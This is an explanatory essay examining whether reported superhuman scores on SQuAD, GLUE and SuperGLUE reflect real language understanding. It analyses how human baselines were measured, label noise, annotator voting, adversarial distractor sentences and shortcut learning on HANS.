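Rajpurkar and colleagues responded with a harder version, SQuAD 2.0. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in the paragraph, so a system can succeed by picking the span that looks most relevant, without checking that it answers the question. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions, written by crowdworkers, that look similar but have no answer in the paragraph. The paragraph also had to contain a tempting wrong answer to each one. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and a question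 asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives. Any response other than abstaining scores zero on both measures.

Version 2.0 also changed the human score, which became the score of a small panel. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 new answers per question, recommended spending a minute on each question instead of 24 seconds, and raised the pay to $10.50 an hour. They then took a majority vote among the answers, breaking ties in favor of an answer over an abstention and a shorter span over a longer one.

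In the example with three spans, a panel of five workers voting this way would score between 83% and 88% against three references, depending on which span wins ties, compared with 78.6% for one worker. Voting gives people some of the advantage of a model that always marks the most common span.

The panel scored 86.9% exact match and 89.5% F1 on the test set. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 63.4% and 66.3%. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9%, because nearly half the test questions have no answer. On 20 March 2019, nine months after the paper appeared, a system from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed the panel on both measures.

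| | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD 1.1** | | |
| One worker | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| QANet, March 2018 | 82.7% | 89.0% |
| BERT (Google), October 2018 | 87.4% | 93.2% |
| ANNA (LG), July 2021 | 90.6% | 95.7% |
| **SQuAD 2.0** | | |
| Vote of about five workers | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| Best system in the 2018 paper | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| IE-Net (Ricoh), June 2021 | 90.9% | 93.2% |

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) puts the final margins over people at 8.3 points of exact match on version 1.1 and 4.1 points on version 2.0. In token F1, the margins are 4.5 and 3.8 points. The choice of measure therefore matters a lot on version 1.1 and hardly at all on version 2.0. This is partly because the human score comes from one worker on version 1.1 but from a vote among workers on version 2.0, and partly because the two measures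 are identical on questions with no answer, which only version 2.0 includes.

### How much of the lead the missing reference could explain

The published scores limit how much of the 8.3 points could come from the missing reference, but don't determine the exact amount. These limits assume that each question has exactly three answers and that workers choose their spans independently. People failed to match either of their two references on 17.7% of the questions. If all of these failures came from questions on which workers split evenly between two spans, a third reference would halve them. People would then score just over 91%, slightly above the best system. If the failures all came from mistakes no other worker would make, a third reference would add nothing.

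The truth must lie between the two. Disagreement over inessential phrases is closer to the first case, so the extra reference may well account for several of the 8.3 points. The systems' lead over the panel on version 2.0 is harder to dismiss, because voting removes much of the noise in individual answers.

But the panel consisted of crowdworkers, and more careful people do better. When a group of researchers later answered questions from the original SQuAD, they scored well above the crowdworkers and about level with the best systems of 2019. That makes it hard to argue that those systems read Wikipedia paragraphs better than a careful person does.

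### Distracting sentences

If a system understands a paragraph, adding an irrelevant sentence shouldn't change its answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this on 1,000 questions from the development set. They built each distracting sentence in four steps:

- Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
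- Take a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
- Turn the question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
- Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

Jia and Liang then put the sentence at the end of the paragraph. Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In 96.6% of the failures of the four systems they examined closely, the wrong answer came from the added sentence.

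People's F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, largely because of how the test was scored. For each question, Jia and Liang had up to five versions of the added sentence and counted only the one that produced the worst answer. When five groups of people answer the same question, one will sometimes get it wrong whatever the added sentence says. A fairer comparison uses one randomly chosen sentence per question. On that test, people's F1 fell by only 3.4 points, to 89.2%, while the sixteen systems' average fell by 29 points, to about 47%.

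The systems had apparently learned to look for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. This works well on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs because they usually contain only one such phrase, so a system can choose it without checking whether the sentence answers the question.

Jia and Liang also retrained one system on data that included distracting sentences, and its F1 on paragraphs with such sentences rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

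None of these systems had overtaken people, though. The best system of the time scored 84.7% F1 on the standard test, and the experiment came before BERT and its successors, so it can't show that the later record-holders had the same weakness. Evidence on stronger systems comes from the researchers who answered the questions themselves, because they also took SQuAD-style tests based on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Their F1 fell by between 0.1 and 3.0 points, and they still scored substantially higher than the best SQuAD systems on all three tests. The systems had matched them on the original questions partly because the text came from Wikipedia.

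### Faulty questions

A system can also gain or lose points because the reference is wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7% had an answer in the paragraph. Questions with this label make up almost half of the test set, so a perfect reader might lose three or four points by answering the mislabeled ones, still well short of the 13 points that the human panel lost.

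Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, looked for faulty items with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to find bad questions. They had the answers of 161 systems to all 11,873 development questions of SQuAD 2.0, about 1.9 million responses. In the fullest of their main models, the probability that a system gets a question right is

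λ / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the system's skill and β is the question's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer rises as skill increases relative to difficulty, and γ, the question's discriminability, sets how steeply it rises. The term λ caps the probability for questions that almost nobody can get right. A computer estimates all four together from the pattern of right and wrong responses, without using the text.

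A negative γ can help identify a flawed question, because it means that weaker systems match the reference more often than stronger ones do. The question with the most negative γ is "Why did demand for rentals decrease?", and its answer is that demand for higher-quality housing increased.

Rodriguez and colleagues inspected sixty questions, ten from each of six groups. Questions with negative discriminability were wrong or flawed much more often than those in most of the other groups. Low values of λ also indicated problems, as with a question that asks for two examples of types of Turing machines. Its reference omits five types, and a system can't mark two separate spans anyway. The sixty questions are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the dataset's error rate. The judgements are also not very reliable. When three of the researchers classified questions as correct, flawed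 or wrong, their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.344.

A system can match faulty reference answers because it is overfit. Nearly all the systems that Rodriguez and colleagues compared in detail, including one of the best, failed on questions with low discriminability, which are the most prone to errors. Only ARSG-BERT did well on them, and they describe it as overfit, meaning that it had adapted to the particular questions in the development set. It scored only 74.7% exact match on the hidden test set, 12 points below people.

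### Models that never trained on SQuAD

The top systems on the leaderboard were fine-tuned on SQuAD's own training questions. A general chatbot may answer correctly but not phrase the answer as a SQuAD annotator would. If it replies "Precipitation falls because of gravity" where the reference is "gravity", it scores zero on exact match and 0.33 on token F1.

Declerck and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which ChatGPT did 20% worse than the best fine-tuned systems on SQuAD 2.0. It is unclear how much of that gap reflects comprehension, because some of the lost points may have come from wording. The result is also weak evidence about general models in 2026, which are far more capable. Still, the comparison suggests that the record scores of 2021 came from models trained for this test, and that a model could be useful for answering questions without matching those scores.

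Competition on SQuAD has largely stopped. The top entries on both leaderboards date from the summer of 2021, and the last submissions listed for version 2.0 are from September 2023. As of March 2025, the code behind the leaderboard had last changed in October 2023, according to *Visually Explore the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software.

Researchers have continued to use SQuAD's questions in other tests. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) combines 1,032 questions that have no known answer with 2,337 answerable ones from SQuAD and two similar datasets. Models must tell the two kinds apart, so where an annotator would have ended the answer span no longer affects the score.

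## GLUE: untrained annotators against trained systems

The systems that beat people at SQuAD were trained on tens of thousands of questions with answers, while the crowdworkers had only brief instructions. On the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a benchmark from 2018, researchers recorded how much practice people had and then trained a model on fewer examples.

GLUE combines nine existing datasets of English sentences and sentence pairs. A team trains its system on each dataset's training examples, then submits the system's answers for the test items to a server that keeps the reference labels private. The server returns a score for each task and the average of the nine.

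### Five crowdworkers with twenty examples each

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured human performance on all nine GLUE tasks with one procedure. Crowdworkers read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, with a button that revealed the reference labels. Anyone who got less than 65% right could not continue, but this was a weak filter because workers could change their answers after seeing the labels. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test items per task (145 for the smallest task). Nangia and Bowman compared the majority label with the reference, or the mean rating for the one task that used a scale. The overall human score was 87.1.

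Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance on GLUE conservative because the crowdworkers weren't experts and had very little training, so better-prepared people should score higher. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study that also used a majority vote. The crowdworkers judged whether each sentence sounded fluent and came from a native speaker, and their instructions didn't mention grammar.

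The baseline is generous in another respect, because it is the score of a panel, like the human score on SQuAD 2.0. A typical crowdworker would probably have scored below 87.1. The effect of voting is visible in RTE, one of GLUE's inference tasks, where the panel matched 93.6% of the reference labels. Inter-annotator agreement in the four datasets that make up RTE was 80%, 89.2%, 87.8% and 97%, so the panel also scored above the agreement rate for three of them.

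The systems in the title are Google's BERT and BigBird, a variant of BERT trained on several tasks together. The table gives their May 2019 scores. For tasks with two measures or two test sets, it shows only the first, but the overall score uses both.

| Task | Question for the annotator | Training examples | People | BERT | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
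| SST-2 | Is it positive or negative? | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 3,700 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Quora | Are two questions paraphrases? | 364,000 | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow, contradict or neither? | 393,000 | 92.0 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
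| RTE | Does the second sentence follow? | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | Does the second sentence follow? (depends on a pronoun) | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **Overall** | | | **87.1** | **80.5** | **83.9** |

The CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest are percentages of correct answers. BigBird's QNLI score comes from a revised test set, on which BERT scored 1.6 points higher than on the original.

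### The lead that came from one small task

The best overall score was 70.0 when GLUE launched and 83.9 on 24 May 2019. By early July it was 88.4, which is 1.3 points above people, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE*, the paper that introduced a harder successor. By 2023 the human baseline had slipped to 23rd place on the leaderboard, according to Tedeschi and colleagues in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

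In May, people led BigBird by 3.2 points on average across the nine GLUE tasks, entirely because of WNLI. They were 30.8 points ahead on that task, which added 3.4 points to their average lead. On the other eight tasks, people averaged 85.9 and BigBird 86.2, so the two were already about level.

WNLI has only 147 test items. Answering them requires working out what a pronoun refers to, and they were designed to contain no statistical cues that would give the answer away. In May, no system on the leaderboard did better than always giving the most common label, which is right 65.1% of the time. The panel's 95.9% makes it hard to believe that the task was broken, which several teams had suggested to excuse their results. However, Wang and colleagues point out that sentences from the training set often reappear in the development set with a different second sentence and the opposite label, so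 a system that memorised the training set could do far worse than chance there.

Within a few months, researchers raised the best WNLI score to 90.4% by generating extra training examples. If July's record system scored 90.4% on WNLI, that task accounts for about 2.8 of the 4.5 points the overall record gained after May. Systems were ahead of people on four of the nine tasks but still trailed them on WNLI and on RTE, where the best score was 86.3%.

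### Quora's idea of the same question

Systems had their largest lead on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset from the question-and-answer website Quora. The panel matched 80.4% of the reference labels and BigBird matched 89.6%. With 500 items, the margin of error on the human score is about 3.5 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. (It could explain BERT's lead of 1.5 points on QNLI.)

Nangia and Bowman printed 25 randomly chosen question pairs with their labels. A question about preparing for a job interview and one about preparing for "my first job interview" are labeled as paraphrases. But a question asking which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education and one asking which countries offer Indian students free education are labeled as not paraphrases. An annotator who treats small differences the same way in both pairs will disagree with one of the labels.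 Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material Quora used to create the dataset, and they struggled to write short instructions that fitted the labels.

The published scores also reveal which way people erred. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2*t* / (2*t* + *e*)

where *t* is the share of all pairs that someone correctly identifies as paraphrases and *e* is the share of wrong answers. People had an F1 of 0.595 and were wrong on 19.6% of pairs, so *t* is 14.4%. For BigBird, with an F1 of 0.727 and errors on 10.4%, *t* is 13.8%. Both found about the same number of paraphrases. People's extra errors, nine or ten in every hundred pairs, must therefore be pairs that they called paraphrases and the reference did not. The calculation is approximate, because the panel saw only a sample of the test set, but the scores on MRPC follow the same pattern. There, people and BigBird each found about 60 paraphrases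 per hundred pairs, and people wrongly added about seven more than BigBird did. The crowdworkers had a looser idea of a paraphrase than the reference labels of either dataset.

Their practice examples may have made this worse. The workers practised on development pairs, and 11 of the 25 that Nangia and Bowman printed are paraphrases. BigBird's scores imply that only between 14% and 24% of the Quora test pairs are paraphrases, so the workers may have expected too many in the test set.

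Nangia and Bowman also gave BERT less training data. With 5,000 Quora examples instead of 364,000, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 82.2%, slightly above the panel. With 1,000 examples it was 77.8% and with 500 it was 75.4%, both below the panel. This fits the idea that the systems' lead came from learning Quora's convention, but doesn't prove it, because extra examples can also teach a model to recognise paraphrases in general. BERT's accuracy also fell on MNLI, from 86.7% to 61.8% with 500 examples, although people beat even the fully trained BERT on that task.

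Whether the lead counts as skill depends on what the system is for. If Quora wants a program that applies its rule to new questions, then learning the rule is part of the skill, and BigBird applies it better than five annotators who were given 20 examples. But the lead is poor evidence that BigBird is better at telling when two questions mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman think that people given more examples might also learn the finer points of the labels. The lead also doesn't show that the systems had learned the habits of particular annotators. Later experiments tested that by identifying individual annotators.

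### Items on which all five agreed

Nangia and Bowman suspected that unclear instructions were lowering people's scores, so they looked at the items on which all five workers gave the same answer. This should remove most items that are unclear under the instructions and most that people find hard. BERT had learned what the labels meant from large training sets, so only the hard items should have lowered its score. Nangia and Bowman scored BERT on the same items, with help from BERT's creators and the GLUE team.

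| Task | People: all items | People: unanimous | BERT: all items | BERT: unanimous | Gap: all items | Gap: unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 83.6 | 60.5 | 69.2 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 97.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| MRPC | 80.8 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 88.9 | −4.6 | 1.3 |
| STS-B (Pearson) | 92.7 | 98.9 | 87.6 | 95.8 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| STS-B (Spearman) | 92.6 | 94.7 | 86.5 | 82.3 | 6.1 | 12.4 |
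| Quora | 80.4 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 92.5 | −8.9 | −3.1 |
| MNLI | 92.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 96.4 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 97.4 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 23.5 | 24.4 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 97.5 | 65.1 | 59.3 | 30.8 | 38.2 |
| **Overall** | **87.1** | **93.7** | **80.5** | **83.5** | **6.6** | **10.2** |

People's overall lead grew by 3.6 points on these figures, although the paper's text gives 3.1. People overtook BERT on MRPC and QNLI, and BERT's lead on Quora shrank by almost two thirds. Nangia and Bowman think the MRPC and Quora results support their suspicion about the instructions.

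BERT scored higher on the items where all five annotators agreed in nearly every task, whereas a model that had learned only the quirks of the reference labels might be expected to do worse on such clear cases. BERT's score fell only on WNLI and on one of the two measures for STS-B, and neither drop is good evidence that it had learned those quirks. On WNLI, BERT did no better than a program that always gives the most common label, so its score may have fallen only because that label was rarer among the unanimous items. STS-B uses a rating scale, and five people are most likely to agree on ratings at the ends of the scale. The unanimous items would then include many tied ratings, which could raise Pearson's correlation and lower Spearman's, as happened with BERT.

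The wider gap is also weaker evidence of human skill than it looks, because people's answers determined which items counted. Suppose five annotators are each right on 80% of the items in a yes-or-no task, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority label is right 94.2% of the time, but when all five agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. A model that is right on 90% of items, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, scores 90% both on all items and on the unanimous ones. Counting only unanimous items widens the gap from about four points to ten, even though those items are no easier or harder than the rest for either the people or the model. A fairer test would also exclude the items on which the model was least confident.

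The Quora result is more informative because limiting the comparison to pairs on which all five workers agreed should have helped people there too. Even on those pairs, the workers contradicted the reference label 10.6% of the time. Independent mistakes would almost never produce so many unanimous errors. Either the workers shared an understanding of the question that differed from Quora's, or some of the reference labels were wrong. BERT matched 92.5% of the labels on the same pairs, so random errors in the labels can account for only part of the disagreement.

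### Agreement by accident

Annotators can agree unanimously on an unclear item. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) estimates how many such items remain when a benchmark builder keeps only those on which annotators agree. In its model, every item is either easy or hard. Annotators always agree on easy items and label hard ones by coin flip, so they sometimes agree on a hard item by chance.

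Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, with both labels equally common. Kappa is 0.8, which many researchers consider good. But if the annotators guess at random on hard items, they agree on those items as often as they disagree, so the 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the 900 agreed items are also hard. That is 11% of the items that appear clean, and at 95% confidence it could be as much as 13.8%. For a published two-annotator study with 992 items and 121 disagreements, the same calculation gives up to 15%.

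Adding annotators makes chance agreement on hard items much less likely. Five annotators guessing between two labels all agree only once in 16 tries, on average. If five annotators agree on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is likely to be about 0.64, low enough for many researchers to reject the dataset, yet at most 5% of the 660 are hard items agreed on by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman therefore recommend testing on the agreed items and publishing an estimate of the remaining noise.

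Nangia and Bowman had five annotators, so the fair-coin version of the model is reassuring for their yes-or-no tasks. But the annotators' guesses may be biased in the same direction. If each worker has a 90% chance of calling a hard Quora pair a paraphrase, all five will agree on 59% of the hard pairs. The workers did call too many pairs paraphrases. The unanimous items also kept their original reference labels, which agreement among five new people does not correct.

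### Word overlap on the inference task

A high score on MNLI, the largest of GLUE's inference tasks, could come from a shortcut. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence in each MNLI pair to go with a given first one. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the answer is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples in which this cue gives the right answer and 261 in which it doesn't. They suspect that any inference dataset crowdworkers wrote this way would have the same bias, which would make the bias an annotator habit.

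To find out whether models relied on such cues, they built a test called HANS with 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs but not in the other half. HANS covers three kinds of overlap:

- **Lexical overlap:** the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
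- **Subsequence:** it is an unbroken run of words from the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI, and it scored 84.1% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When the answer was not entailment, it was right on about 16% of the lexical-overlap pairs, 4% of the subsequence pairs and 16% of the constituent pairs. Guessing would give 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that only swaps subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

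People also found HANS hard. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. But they did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they weren't relying on overlap. Three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97%. HANS's reference labels follow from the grammar of its templates and not from crowdworkers' judgements, so it also avoids the problem with Quora's labels.

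BERT probably did not get most of its MNLI score from this shortcut. The 2,419 examples that McCoy and colleagues counted make up only 0.6% of the training set, and the 261 misleading ones less than 0.1%. If the test set is similar, a model could get every misleading pair wrong and lose very little accuracy. HANS therefore exposes a weakness that MNLI hardly tests. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed, at 84.4%. In some cases the extra training replaced one shortcut with another. For example, a version of BERT whose extra training, for certain passive sentences, included only misleading examples got every valid inference of that kind wrong.

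Later models vary widely in their accuracy on HANS. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested chat models with and without MNLI examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on the misleading pairs only, with BERT's results from McCoy and colleagues for comparison.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 16% | 4% | 16% |
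| Llama 2 Chat 70B, no examples | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, three MNLI examples | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

With three examples, Llama 2 answered entailment almost every time, whether or not that was right. GPT-4 didn't, and it also got about 96% of the valid inferences right. Much stronger models have followed GPT-4's release in 2023, but smaller models still often get the misleading pairs wrong. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.9% on HANS pairs with entailment and 42.3% on those without. BERT's weakness also remains hard to correct without training on HANS-like examples. In *UNMASK* (2026), a method that searches for shortcuts and corrects for them raised a small BERT model's score on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs from 9.5% to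 54.3%, but results varied widely between training runs.

Models given examples in the prompt have also improved on MNLI itself, and their remaining errors there look different from BERT's failures on HANS. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) read 40 MNLI items on which the largest Llama 3.1 model disagreed with the reference label, and found at least some room for interpretation in all 40.

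## SuperGLUE: an audit of how human baselines were measured

By July 2019, systems had passed the human score on GLUE, and the benchmark's creators had a harder replacement ready. SuperGLUE keeps GLUE's two hardest tasks and adds six new ones, and its headline score is the average of the eight. Wang and colleagues put human performance at 89.8. Their best baseline, a version of BERT with extra training on related datasets, scored 71.5, and they expected the gap to be hard to close.

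Models passed SuperGLUE's human baseline within two years of the benchmark's release. In January 2021, Microsoft announced a score of 89.9 for its DeBERTa model and 90.3 for an ensemble, which combines the answers of several trained versions. In *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, Endicott dates a Google system's score of 90.2 to 5 January and the ensemble's score to 6 January. Microsoft called its result a milestone but said DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, since people can take on a new task with few or no examples. In VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, Sam Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, doubted that the benchmark could detect much further progress.

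### A lead that came from one task

DeBERTa's lead depended on MultiRC, one of the new tasks. The reader gets a paragraph, a question and a list of candidate answers, and marks each candidate as true or false. The task score is the average of F1 over all the candidates and the share of questions on which the reader marks every candidate correctly.

On the leaderboard of 6 January 2021, the DeBERTa ensemble led the human baseline by 0.5 points overall, but without MultiRC it would have trailed. On MultiRC, DeBERTa averaged 76.0 and people averaged 66.9, and that 9.1-point gap added 1.1 points to its overall lead. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3. The human score on MultiRC is also one of the least certain because, as Wang and colleagues note, it comes from a smaller release of the test set than the one the systems were scored on.

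### Ten human scores

In their 2023 audit, Declerck and colleagues traced how researchers had measured each human score on SuperGLUE. They counted ten tasks, including two diagnostic sets that don't affect the overall score. On six of the ten, at least one of the five leading systems scored above the human baseline.

| Task | Items people labelled (share of test set) | Human score | Pay per hour | People | Best system |
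|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 (3%) | vote of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CommitmentBank | 100 (40%) | vote of five | $23.75 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | 100 (20%) | vote of five | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | 166 (100%) | vote of four | – | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 (100%) | – | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | 500 (17%) | vote of five | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Word-in-Context | 300 (21%) | average of four people | – | 80.0 | 77.7 |
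| WSC | 146 (100%) | vote of five | $23.75 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Broad diagnostic | 100 (9%) | vote of five | $23.75 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| Gender diagnostic | 100 (28%) | vote of five | $23.75 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

A dash means the audit gives no figure. Tasks with two measures show only the first. The 100% for MultiRC is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' note about a smaller release.

The systems' win on the gender diagnostic means very little. The sentences in this test come in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and the score is the share of pairs for which a system gives the same answer to both. Wang and colleagues warn that a system can get a perfect score by always giving the same answer. Vega v2, then the top system overall, scored 100.0 on this test but −0.4 on the broad diagnostic, where zero means that the answers have no relation to the labels. It was probably giving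 nearly the same answer to everything. One of SuperGLUE's simplest baselines, which averages word vectors, has the same two scores. The other four systems scored lower than people on the gender diagnostic, so a fairer count is five wins on the eight tasks that count toward the headline score.

### Small samples

Declerck and colleagues say the most glaring problem is that people and systems were mostly tested on different sets of items. But if researchers pick a small sample at random, it is as likely to overstate human performance as to understate it, so this flaw only adds uncertainty.

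On some SuperGLUE tasks, the human score comes from so few items that sampling error could account for the best system's lead. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage, and the human score covers 100 of its 3,245 test questions. That gives a margin of error of about six points either way, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could be chance. The 2.8-point lead on CommitmentBank, also measured on 100 items, could be chance too. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, people got all 100 sampled items right, but a panel with a true accuracy of 96.4% could also do that. The systems' accuracy of 99.4% may therefore be higher or lower than people's true accuracy. Only the leads on ReCoRD and MultiRC look too big to be explained by sampling error, and the lead on RTE is borderline.

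The remedy is cheap. Whoever holds the reference labels could score the systems on the same 100 items that people answered.

### Votes, screening and pay

Several features of SuperGLUE raise the human scores, whereas Declerck and colleagues argue that the flaws they list limit human performance and help systems. Most of the human scores come from a vote, which usually scores higher than a typical voter. Wang and colleagues hired their own crowdworkers for six tasks, including the two diagnostics. Workers on these tasks first practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker could continue. The human score on these tasks is therefore the vote of five people from the better half of the pool.

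The choice of tasks also favoured people. Wang and colleagues dropped candidates that were too hard for people without long training or too easy for their baseline systems. One of the rejected tasks was a paraphrase test on which BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. A benchmark that excludes such tasks will start with people ahead on every task. Where the human score comes from 100 items, some tasks may have passed the filter because the sample happened to be easy.

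On Word-in-Context, by contrast, the human score is an average of individuals, which lowers it compared with a vote, as on SQuAD 1.1.

Low pay may also lower the human score if it leads people to rush. Annotators earned $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a test in which the reader fills a gap in a sentence about a news story, and the best system outscores people there by 4.7 points. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the pay is one reason. But people also score below the best system on BoolQ, where annotators earned $23.75 an hour, the most of any task. Separating the effect of pay from that of the task would require running the same task at two pay rates, and the audit includes no such experiment. Declerck and colleagues also object, fairly, that papers often leave out who the annotators were and what instructions they had, but these omissions don't change either score.

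### Labels that only a trained system can predict

Some of the reference labels are wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a "perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", yet the reference answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes. In a MultiRC question about what changes the motion of an object, the answer "Mass of the object" is labeled true, but "The object's mass" is labeled false.

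Any consistent reader, human or machine, will get one of the two answers about mass wrong, so errors like this lower both scores. Odd labels that follow a rule favour the system, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations. In another MultiRC question, about which two people a pair of characters are planning to murder, "Miriam and Bruno's father" counts as true, but so do "Bruno's father" and "Guy's wife", though each is only half the answer. Declerck and colleagues report that such cases are very frequent. The MultiRC training set has about 5,100 labelled candidates, enough for a system to learn that half an answer counts, while a person who takes the question literally will reject half an answer. This lowers the human score and raises the system's, and it could account for part of the lead that the 2021 record depended on.

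Declerck and colleagues' criticism of CommitmentBank is less convincing. In this task, the reader sees a short text and decides whether a clause from it is true, false or undetermined. When a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", the reference label for "they should abolish it" is false. Declerck and colleagues object that failing to believe something doesn't make it false, and they think such labels are easy for machines and confusing for people. But the labels record how far the speaker seems committed to the clause, and someone who says this normally means that abolition would be a mistake. The crowdworkers don't seem to have been confused, since their vote matched the reference on 98.9% of items.

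Declerck and colleagues picked their examples by hand and give no error rate, so the total effect of bad labels on SuperGLUE is unknown. Overlap between training and test items also raises a system's score, by an unknown amount. They cite an experiment on a different dataset, WebQuestions, in which a model's exact-match score fell from 76% to below 2% on items where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

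### Word-in-Context

On Word-in-Context, the flaws mostly put people at a disadvantage, but none of the five systems scored higher than people did. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two short contexts. "Board", for example, has different meanings in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows". The contexts are example sentences from WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, and the reference label depends on whether the dictionary lists both sentences under the same sense.

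Four people who were not lexicographers labelled 100 pairs each, with some overlap, for 300 different pairs in total. They did not see the dictionaries' definitions. They scored 79% to 82%, averaging 80%, while the five systems scored 77.1% to 77.7%.

The narrow range makes the human score look more precise than it is. If all four people had a true accuracy of 80%, their scores on 100 pairs each would typically spread over about eight points by chance. The margin of error on the average is about 4.5 points, so the human lead of 2.3 points over the best of these systems could also be due to chance.

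A vote among annotators would probably have raised the human score, but the gain would be limited because readers without definitions are likely to get the same pairs wrong. The systems had 6,000 training pairs to learn how dictionaries separate senses, yet did no better than people who had to guess at those distinctions.

### Twenty-five people in Copenhagen

Word-in-Context was built on the assumption that dictionary examples separate senses clearly enough for annotators to work without definitions. Declerck and colleagues tested this in 2022 by asking 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen about six pairs from the dataset. The contexts below are shortened.

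| Word | Contexts | Reference label | Voted "same" | Voted "different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | "the line was dead" / "A dedicated line" | same | 11 | 14 |
| love | "A mother's love" / "her first love" | different | 9 | 16 |
| work | "This dough does not work easily" / "Work the phones" | different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | "Fall asleep" / "She fell to pieces" | same | 7 | 17 |
| picture | "a depressing picture of life" / "no clear picture of himself" | different | 18 | 7 |
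| take | "Do you take sugar" / "A reading was taken" | different | 4 | 21 |

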